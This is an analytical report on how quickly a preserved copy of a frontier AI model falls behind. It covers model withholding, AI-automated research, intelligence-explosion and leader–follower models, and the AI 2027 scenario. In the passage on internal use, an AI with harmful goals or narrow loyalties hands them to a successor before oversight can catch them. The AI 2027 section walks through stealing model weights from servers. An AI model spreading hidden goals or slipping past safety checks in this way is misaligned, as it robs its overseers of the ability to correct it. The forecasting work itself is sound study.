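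Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same November price for both models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable at that price, so running costs probably aren't why Mythos is restricted now. They may still have mattered in April, because scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3.

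A developer may also withhold a model to stay ahead. AI Frontiers points out that a company whose AI system speeds up its research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. Anthropic reported in a risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. That doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the model to stay ahead, since it would presumably have used the model just as heavily if it had also sold it.

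A developer can have both safety and competitive reasons for the same decision. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also worsen the risks of rapid progress. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

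### What followers lose and what they keep

When a developer withholds a model, followers can't use its answers, probe its weaknesses or speed up their own research with it. AI Futures Notes describes helping rivals in these ways as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models publicly.

But followers still learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could reach this level, and the system card gave them scores to aim for on dozens of benchmarks. They could also still use and distil the models on sale, including GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released later in April and which scores only about 2 points lower than Mythos Preview. From June they also had Fable 5.

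Selling access to the model would not have revealed Anthropic's methods. The company interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it considered the details too sensitive to publish. So withholding the model mostly delayed other developers' access to its answers. If they could start learning from a similar model nine weeks after the announcement, the restriction probably delayed them by at most nine weeks.

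### Does internal use concentrate power?

AI Futures Notes, a blog by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that delaying public release can make the world less safe if the developer keeps using the model internally. A company's AI could do AI research and build a stronger successor. If the first AI has harmful goals or serves only a few people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty before the public sees either model, so a safety check just before public release would come too late.

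A long delay also leaves the strongest AI with very few people, so others can't use it to defend themselves, study its dangers or understand what is coming. According to the post, giving the model to selected partners probably doesn't solve this, because most of the benefits come from wide use. The post recommends that developers delay public release only if they also slow down development and internal use. On this view, Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. The post presents this view as tentative and easily changed.

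AI Frontiers raises the same concern that the most powerful systems will become invisible to the public and to governments, but draws a different conclusion. It recommends that developers tell the government about their strongest internal models and let official testers examine them earlier. It also says the delay could serve as an "adaptation buffer", similar to the preparation time that AISI describes.

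Firefox shows how such a buffer can work. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mythos 5.2 still found bugs at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had released these skills to everyone on the same day, attackers could have looked for the same bugs.

AI Futures Notes accepts that withholding reduces misuse in the short term but considers the effect over one to five years unclear. Developers could keep the buffer permanently by never selling their best models, but this would be expensive and take great discipline. If they later began selling them, society would face a sudden jump in capability.

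Withholding a model stops rivals from learning from its answers, but it gives weaker protection against theft because the weights sit on the developer's servers either way. AI Frontiers argues that a spy who wants to overtake the leader has to steal an internal model, since a released one is already months old. Keeping models internal for longer therefore makes them more valuable to steal. Google has described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the fifth of which should stop the most capable attackers.

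For Mythos Preview, the case for a short restriction seems stronger. The danger was specific, defenders used the time, and the public had a similar model within four months of Mythos Preview's first internal use. The case against withholding a model gets stronger the longer the delay and the more the internal model speeds up research.

It also affects people who want to store copies as insurance against a single dominant developer. If they can store only released models, even a copy made on release day starts about 1.5 to 3.5 months behind what the developer is using.

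### A longer lag or a hidden one?

The evidence from 2026 does not show that withholding has made the lag longer. Open-weight models outscored o1, o3 and GPT-5 seven to nine months after those models were released. Forecasts by scaling01 have open-weight models catching up with Mythos Preview 6.5 to 8.9 months after Fable 5's release. This comparison is limited because it relies on forecasts and combines Fable 5's release date with Mythos Preview's score.

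Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that the US testing centre CAISI found open models falling further behind the American frontier. CAISI compared publicly available models, so withheld models can't explain the widening gap.

It is also unclear whether developers now keep models internal for longer, because dates are available for too few of those models. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that leading models typically spent months in internal use before release, and METR learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released.

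The gap has become harder to see. The unreleased models fit badly with the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, though public models alone could support it, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Infobae, adding the unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement from 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic gave METR access.

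Faster progress would also widen the gap created by the same release delay. At 15 ECI points a year, a model that stays internal for three months puts its developer nearly 4 points ahead of what the public can use. At twice that pace, the gap would be 7.5 points.

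## Do laboratories that automate research pull ahead faster?

A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and the frontier may then pull away from a frozen copy faster than the usual 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that AI was doing much of their research work. So far, the scores of released models show no clear change in the frontier's pace.

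### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that these figures use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

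Anthropic calculated these shares from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. It promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. Even if the shares are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A task counts as led by Claude once human direction is loose enough, so a modest improvement in the model could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4 within months.

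In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude sped up code for training a model by a factor of 52. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of about 4, according to Winsome Marketing's blog summary of Anthropic's claims. In another experiment, Claude did AI safety research in a restricted setting, but the findings did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

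OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the share must have started below 1% to grow 100-fold, and OpenAI did not say how large it had become.

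### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company accepts that this overstates the gain. The Decoder reports that the median staff estimate was that AI made them four times as productive, and that human code review has become the bottleneck. Research as a whole has sped up less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

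Part of the difference follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about how slow steps limit a process. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would move 1.35 times as fast. If instead 90% of the work went twice as fast, research would move 1.8 times as fast.

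Human attention is one of the slow steps. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents Anthropic's employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 10% of these sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

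Computation is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its weight in producing research. With a weight of one third, making researchers four times as productive would speed up research by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, if the number of chips stayed the same. This rough calculation could explain how staff can feel four times as productive while research moves less than twice as fast.

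### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested how much agents can contribute on their own to a problem that people have worked on for years. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contestants and estimated from their answers that a skilled person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by another 1%.

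METR then gave agents the record-holding code from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, and let them spend more than $10,000 trying to improve it. For each model, it looked for the break-even budget, above which a person would achieve a larger improvement than an agent for the same money. This budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. For $3,000, a person would save about 1.2% of the training time, or one second.

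GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvement vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, although METR thought the contest would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. According to METR, the break-even budgets are low because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these cheaply, but further spending then achieves little, while people keep finding other kinds.

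These results look modest next to Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up partly because Anthropic's starting code had more room for improvement. A person could make that code 4 times as fast within a day, while two days of skilled work on the speedrun save 1%. A leading developer's main training code is probably closer to the speedrun, because good engineers have already spent years on it.

METR's test may still understate what AI adds to research. It covered only agents working alone, and a researcher working with agents may do better than either would separately. Stronger models have also come out since METR ran the test in summer 2026.

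### Is the frontier already moving faster?

The frontier has risen steadily by roughly 14 to 15 ECI points a year since September 2024, although AI has taken over much of the coding at the leading companies. Either AI helped only a little, or its help mostly made up for research getting harder, or its effects had not yet reached the models on sale.

The main evidence of an acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. But automation is not the only possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues mention Anthropic as an exception to the usual threefold yearly growth in AI companies' revenue, and unusually fast revenue growth could also let it buy chips faster.

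METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic but did not establish the cause. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine that evidence.

Released models are also a late indicator. A model that went on sale in September 2026 depended on research from earlier in the year, when Claude led far less of the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a "reproduction number" loosely based on the one used for epidemics. It compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements reinforce each other from one generation of models to the next. This reinforcement can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate,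 and progress can also be rapid without it.

No company has pulled away from the others so far. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If automation had already given Anthropic a large and growing advantage, Anthropic probably would not have been behind Google before then. However, the index doesn't include Anthropic's stronger internal model.

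### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

Better AI helps researchers build still better AI, but this doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate, because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when the feedback would be strong enough to speed up progress without any growth in staff or computation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

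return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They also estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. Nobody has measured the middle term well, but with these values it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15% to meet this threshold.

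The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, the gain would be 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold increase, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean a gain of about 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold increase.

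The 15% threshold is uncertain. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models of different ages, which probably overstates the effect of computation. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models implies about 4 points instead, which would raise the threshold to about 25%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, which would roughly double the return to research. With both changes, the threshold is about 12%, so even the generous estimate of 9% would fall a little short.

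The gain per point is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with its own researchers' decisions, the 2025 models did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in March 2024 Claude could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later it could do 12-hour tasks. If the trend continues, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks.

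Two of the economists wrote in a separate note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They know of several things that might stop it, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### A model of full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the rapid progress that might follow as AI improves AI software, which here includes algorithms, training data and agent software. The simulation starts when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. No company has reached that point. They assume that software accounts for half of recent progress and computation for the other half, then hold computation constant and simulate only the software improvements.

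Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. They base this partly on surveys of AI researchers. Since software accounts for only half of progress and their model assumes computation stops growing, an eightfold speed-up in software would make overall progress 4 times as fast.

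What happens next depends on the returns to software research, *r*. Better software supplies more AI labour for research, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. The balance between these two effects determines how long each doubling of software efficiency takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here *p* measures how much additional AI labour speeds up research. If *r* is 1, the effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If *p* is 0.5, for example, each doubling would take 6% less time than the one before at the median, 22% less at the top of the range and 68% more at the bottom. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the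 initial jump.

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time. The model therefore includes a ceiling on efficiency, and *r* falls with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching the ceiling. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, counting both software and computation. They call this range "a massive remaining uncertainty".

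| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress would be about 45 ECI points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. So if this model is right, a copy stored on the day of full automation would probably be as outdated after one year as GPT-4 was after three and a half.

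Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The probabilities apply only if full automation happens and nobody pauses to check new AI models for safety or legal risks. But computing power would probably keep growing, which would add to the modeled progress.

Other forecasters have considered a milder acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely effective compute, which combines computation and algorithmic efficiency, was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible if such a system arrives without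 progress speeding up much.

### The same number of chips

The main objection to Davidson and Houlden's model is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

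How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can to some extent, so in their model extra researchers always help, though less and less. If research requires thought and experiments in fixed proportions, automation would soon stop helping. Economists have studied how AI companies divide their spending to see which assumption is closer to the truth, but the results were inconclusive.

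Better methods may also need larger training runs to be useful, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no improvement in algorithms raises a model's capability until the developer trains with more computation. A developer that earns more from better models can buy more chips, but building and installing them takes longer than improving software.

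Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can run away towards infinity only if this time quickly shrinks to almost nothing. If a developer needs three months to train each new model, it can complete the loop only four times a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would not run away the way simpler economic models suggest.

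AI may also speed up only some parts of research. For example, agents could soon exhaust the limited gains from running chips more efficiently, and progress would then depend on improvements they are worse at finding. Cunningham and colleagues expect an early acceleration to be strongest in fields where a computer can easily check the results, such as software and mathematics. A preserved model would then fall behind faster in those fields than in work that requires judgment.

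### How soon a copy would be 8 points behind

For a holder, a faster frontier means that the copy reaches any given gap sooner. The table shows how long a copy of the best model would take to fall 8 ECI points behind, which was the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Both columns are illustrations, not forecasts. The first assumes that all progress comes from research. The second assumes that half comes from research and half from growing computation, which AI does not speed up, so that

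frontier's pace = 15 × (0.5 + 0.5 × research speed-up)

| Research speed-up | All progress from research | Half from research |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 2 times | 3.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 times | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 times | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |

The second column is more realistic, because developers have also been increasing their computation quickly. It assumes that research contributes half of progress, so doubling the speed of research makes the frontier move only 1.5 times as fast. Research may contribute slightly less than half. Its share is about 42% under Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which are a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a four- to fivefold gain from computation.

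The speed-up in the table is relative to the present pace, which already includes some help from AI. Anthropic's estimate of less than twofold is relative to its research without AI, so it can't be applied directly to the 15 points a year. The shortest times are also hard to take literally, because developers release models at intervals. If a frozen copy could fall 8 points behind in two or three weeks, the next release might put it 15 or 20 points behind in a day.

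### If followers automate as well

The frontier can move faster without the leader pulling away from its followers. Suppose someone stores a copy of the leading model when it is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, and everyone then improves at twice the usual 15 points a year. After 3.2 months, the copy is 8 points behind the frontier and the best open-weight model has caught up with the copy. If only the leader speeds up, the copy falls behind the frontier just as fast, but it stays ahead of open-weight models for 6.4 months.

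Followers already have some of what they need to automate research. They can run open-weight models such as Kimi K3 as coding agents, and many can buy access to the leaders' released models. They lack the leaders' newest internal models, and most have far fewer chips. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A follower with a tenth of the computing power could run the same software, but with fewer agents and fewer experiments.

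## Models of a leader and a follower

Whether followers keep up with a leader that automates its research depends on how fast each side improves on its own and how much of the leader's progress leaks to the followers. Researchers have modeled these factors mathematically, with results ranging from near equality to lasting dominance by the leader.

### An equation for the gap

The simplest version, which is an illustration and not a forecast, is

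change in the gap per year = leader's rate − follower's own rate − s × gap

The rates and the gap are in ECI points. The spillover coefficient *s* measures how quickly the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. Spillover grows with the gap because a follower who is further behind has more to copy. The gap stops changing at

steady gap = (leader's rate − follower's own rate) / s

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower would gain 10 without any help, and the gap stays at 8 points, the average for open-weight models in early 2026. Then *s* is (15 − 10)/8, or 0.625 a year. The table shows the gap and the backward-looking lag for other values.

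| Case | Leader's rate | Follower's own rate | s | Steady gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 10 | 0.625 | 8 points | 6.4 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 45 | 10 | 0.625 | 56 points | 15 months |
| Both speed up | 45 | 30 | 0.625 | 24 points | 6.4 months |
| Both speed up, and so does spillover | 45 | 30 | 1.875 | 8 points | 2.1 months |
| No spillover | 15 | 10 | 0 | none, grows by 5 points a year | grows by 4 months a year |
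| Frozen copy | 15 | 0 | 0 | none, grows by 15 points a year | grows by 12 months a year |

If the leader alone tripled its rate, the gap would take several years to approach 56 points. It would be about 30 points after one year and 42 after two.

The result also depends on the follower's own rate, which nobody has measured. If the follower could gain only 5 points a year alone, spillover must account for more of its progress, so *s* would be 1.25 and the gap would grow to 32 points. If it could gain 12, *s* would be 0.375 and the gap would grow to 88. A follower that relies heavily on copying therefore falls behind less when the leader speeds up, as long as it can keep copying. It might not be able to if it fell so far behind that it lacked the chips or the base model to use what it learned.

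A follower might also raise its own rate of progress. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of chips pushes companies towards efficient methods and risky experiments, which larger companies may avoid because a failed training run costs them more. But testing ideas also takes chips, and the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI expects leaders to increasingly use their larger supply of chips to run more AI systems that do research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

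### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies in which AI can do all human work. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

The model tracks three gaps: how good each side's AI is (technology), how widely each side uses it (deployment) and how much hardware each side has to run it. In some versions, it also tracks a gap in other capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, the first two gaps change like this:

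change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

A negative *a* means that the technology gap shrinks by itself as knowledge spreads, and a positive *a* means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The value *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *c* how much better AI encourages wider use. The value *d* is negative, because followers adopt AI too. The gaps close only if

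a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year without the other. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the gaps grow anyway, because *bc* (0.09) is greater than *ad* (0.04).

Sytsma works through four cases, in which hardware is plentiful or scarce and capital adjusts quickly or slowly. Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If *h* is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself and *m* is the effect of income on hardware, then with fast-moving capital this loop makes the gaps grow when

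b × m > a × (h + m)

With *a* and *h* at −0.2 and *m* at 0.05, *b* would have to exceed 0.6. Scarce hardware therefore makes runaway growth harder but doesn't rule it out. When hardware is plentiful, slow-moving capital only delays the growth of the income gap, but when hardware is scarce, that capital becomes part of the feedback and there is no equally simple rule.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps kept growing in about 79% of them, and in 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of those 2,024 cases, 1,942 had a positive *a*. In another 80, the income gap came mainly from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two from the loop between deployment and technology.

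These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than real conditions. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and under the model's conditions every positive value makes the gaps grow, so about 62% of the simulations diverged by assumption. Among the others, a little under half diverged, and only about 5% reached a hundredfold income gap. Many of the divergent runs were also mild. In those that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years.

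The upper limit of 0.50 comes from three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. The fastest leakage in the simulations closes 30% of the gap a year, about half the rate in the first equation. The range of leakage rates is based on estimates of how quickly research knowledge becomes obsolete across the economy, but AI methods have spread faster than that so far.

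Sytsma also tested what could stop a growing gap once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The stronger of two policies restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases with a negative *a*, but in only 6% of those with a positive *a*. The strongest version prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes with a positive *a* if it began early, but only 12% if it began at the fivefold gap. But a follower can rarely cut off the leader's chips, and export controls usually restrict the follower's access instead.

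The model leaves out trade in AI services, alliances and sudden breakthroughs. It keeps every rate constant for twenty years and assumes that both sides can control their AI. Sytsma presents the results as possible dynamics, not a forecast. Obtaining a copy of a strong AI model gives the holder a one-time improvement that narrows the technology gap immediately, but it doesn't change the rates that determine whether the gap widens again.

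### Does a lead last in months or in points?

In Sytsma's simulations, the length of the head start affected how much the gaps grew but had little effect on whether they grew. When capital moved quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%.

An older dispute is about how much a head start matters when progress speeds up. Sytsma cites a 2019 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. He reasoned that a lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. A six-month lead equals 7.5 ECI points if the frontier gains 15 points a year, and 22.5 points if it gains 45. Measured by time horizon, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 3 in the first case and about 23 in the second.

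The economist Robin Hanson has argued against expecting this kind of dominance, because when a company finds a better method, its rivals soon imitate it.

In terms of the gap equation, Kokotajlo and Hanson disagree about the spillover rate, *s*. If the leader and the follower both triple their rates and *s* stays the same, the lag remains 6.4 months and the gap triples to 24 points, as in Kokotajlo's argument. If *s* also triples, the gap remains 8 points and the lag shrinks to about two months, which is closer to Hanson's view.

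The record so far favours Hanson. Progress sped up in 2024, yet o1, o3 and GPT-5 stayed ahead of open-weight models for only about half as long as GPT-4 had. But the comparison covers only four models, and during the same period several Chinese companies began publishing strong models and detailed methods, which could have shortened the lag regardless of how fast progress was.

Leakage may not speed up as easily as research. AI agents could help a follower reconstruct a method from a few hints, but a large training run still takes months and people don't change jobs any faster. A leader can also close one channel for leaks by keeping its best model in-house. If research became several times faster and copying did not, a lag of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today.

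Some people think that even a three-month lead could decide the outcome if the leader were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers what China might do if everyone could see that America would build it three months earlier. China might consider attacking American data centres, or the two countries might reach a deal. The lead would matter because of what the leader could do in those three months, even if its methods leaked soon afterwards.

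### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes a different argument, that leads disappear because extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains. It compares a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. For both, better chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make computation 2.8 times as effective each year. Effective computation therefore grows about 4-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

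They measure the models by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It depends on effective computation *C*:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model's loss can fall below 1.7, so both developers' losses approach the same limit. With these values, the difference in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

Whether this means that capabilities converge depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the first paper, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

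In chess, for example, a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so against human players it is as good as one on a supercomputer. But if the two programs play each other, the one with more computation may keep winning.

The time horizon has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed budget advances 0.55 years for every year of frontier progress. They assume that both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, which is slower than the recent rate. Their formulas give these results:

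| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier's success on four-hour tasks | Fixed-budget model's success | Ratio of their horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 60% | 23% | 7 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | about 210 |

Both developers end up able to do nearly all four-hour tasks, so the gap closes for someone who needs only those. But the difference between the longest tasks they can handle keeps growing, which matters to someone who needs ever longer projects done. The ECI, like task length, has no ceiling. At the same 0.55 rate, the fixed-budget developer would each year gain about 8 points and fall about 7 points further behind.

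The convergence argument also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in methods. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders can keep some improvements secret, but note that scores on a measure with a ceiling still converge, though more slowly, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. A frozen copy gets no further improvements, so the theorem holds for people who train new models on a small budget but not for those who keep an old one.

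In the 2025 paper, the best of the models sold at a similar low price came much closer to the frontier on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared open models of similar size, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

They base their argument on models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and training data written by models, which can teach skills beyond that text. Much of the recent progress at the frontier has come from reinforcement learning, so what they treated as an exception in 2025 now covers a large part of the field. They also expect small differences to matter more in contests, where an opponent looks for situations the other side can't handle.

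### A stolen copy in *AI 2027*

Unlike these models, the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* follows a single copy of the leader's weights after another party obtains it. The scenario is a story based on its writers' forecasts, so it is not evidence of what would happen, but it shows how someone might reason about the value of such a copy.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its own models to speed up research on better methods. Agent-1 makes this research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and later twice as fast. Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps in-house, makes it three times as fast in January 2027. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. AI 2027's summary attributes China's theft to its falling behind in software.

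China's spies could steal Agent-1, which would make Chinese research almost 50% faster. But they expect OpenBrain to tighten its security after a theft, so they wait for a better model because they may get only one chance. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, copying the file of about three terabytes in pieces from around 25 servers in under two hours.

The thieves get a model that is six months ahead of their own and that could, working as a researcher, triple the speed at which they improve their methods. They can use it because they have a large new data centre and have been stealing OpenBrain's methods, and sometimes its code, for years. Russia also steals methods from American companies, but gets little from them because it has no major AI project of its own.

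The stolen copy starts falling behind immediately, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. In March, OpenBrain combines several breakthroughs in a stronger model, Agent-3. The stolen model is therefore the best in the world for about a month, and DeepCent needs part of that time to get it running efficiently.

The scenario attributes about half of progress to better methods and half to more computation. Tripling the rate of progress from methods therefore doubles the overall rate, which suggests that OpenBrain would rebuild a six-month lead in three months over a thief who only ran the copy. It would take even less time if Agent-3 sped up research further. DeepCent can fall behind more slowly by using Agent-2 for its own research, but OpenBrain would be using Agent-3.

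In a related scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent is more than six months behind when it steals Agent-2, while OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American rivals. The theft would therefore bring DeepCent close to several companies at once, and afterwards it would have more than one leader to learn from.

*AI 2027* suggests that if research became 100 times as fast, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 might halve every four days, but perhaps for only five to ten halvings before researchers ran out of improvements. A follower with the same chips could then catch up in methods, though possibly too late to matter. *AI 2027* also says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower than in its story.

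### What a holder would need to keep pace

A holder with computers and researchers could use a frozen copy the way DeepCent uses Agent-2. The copy would write code, run experiments and help train a successor, and only the successor would narrow the gap.

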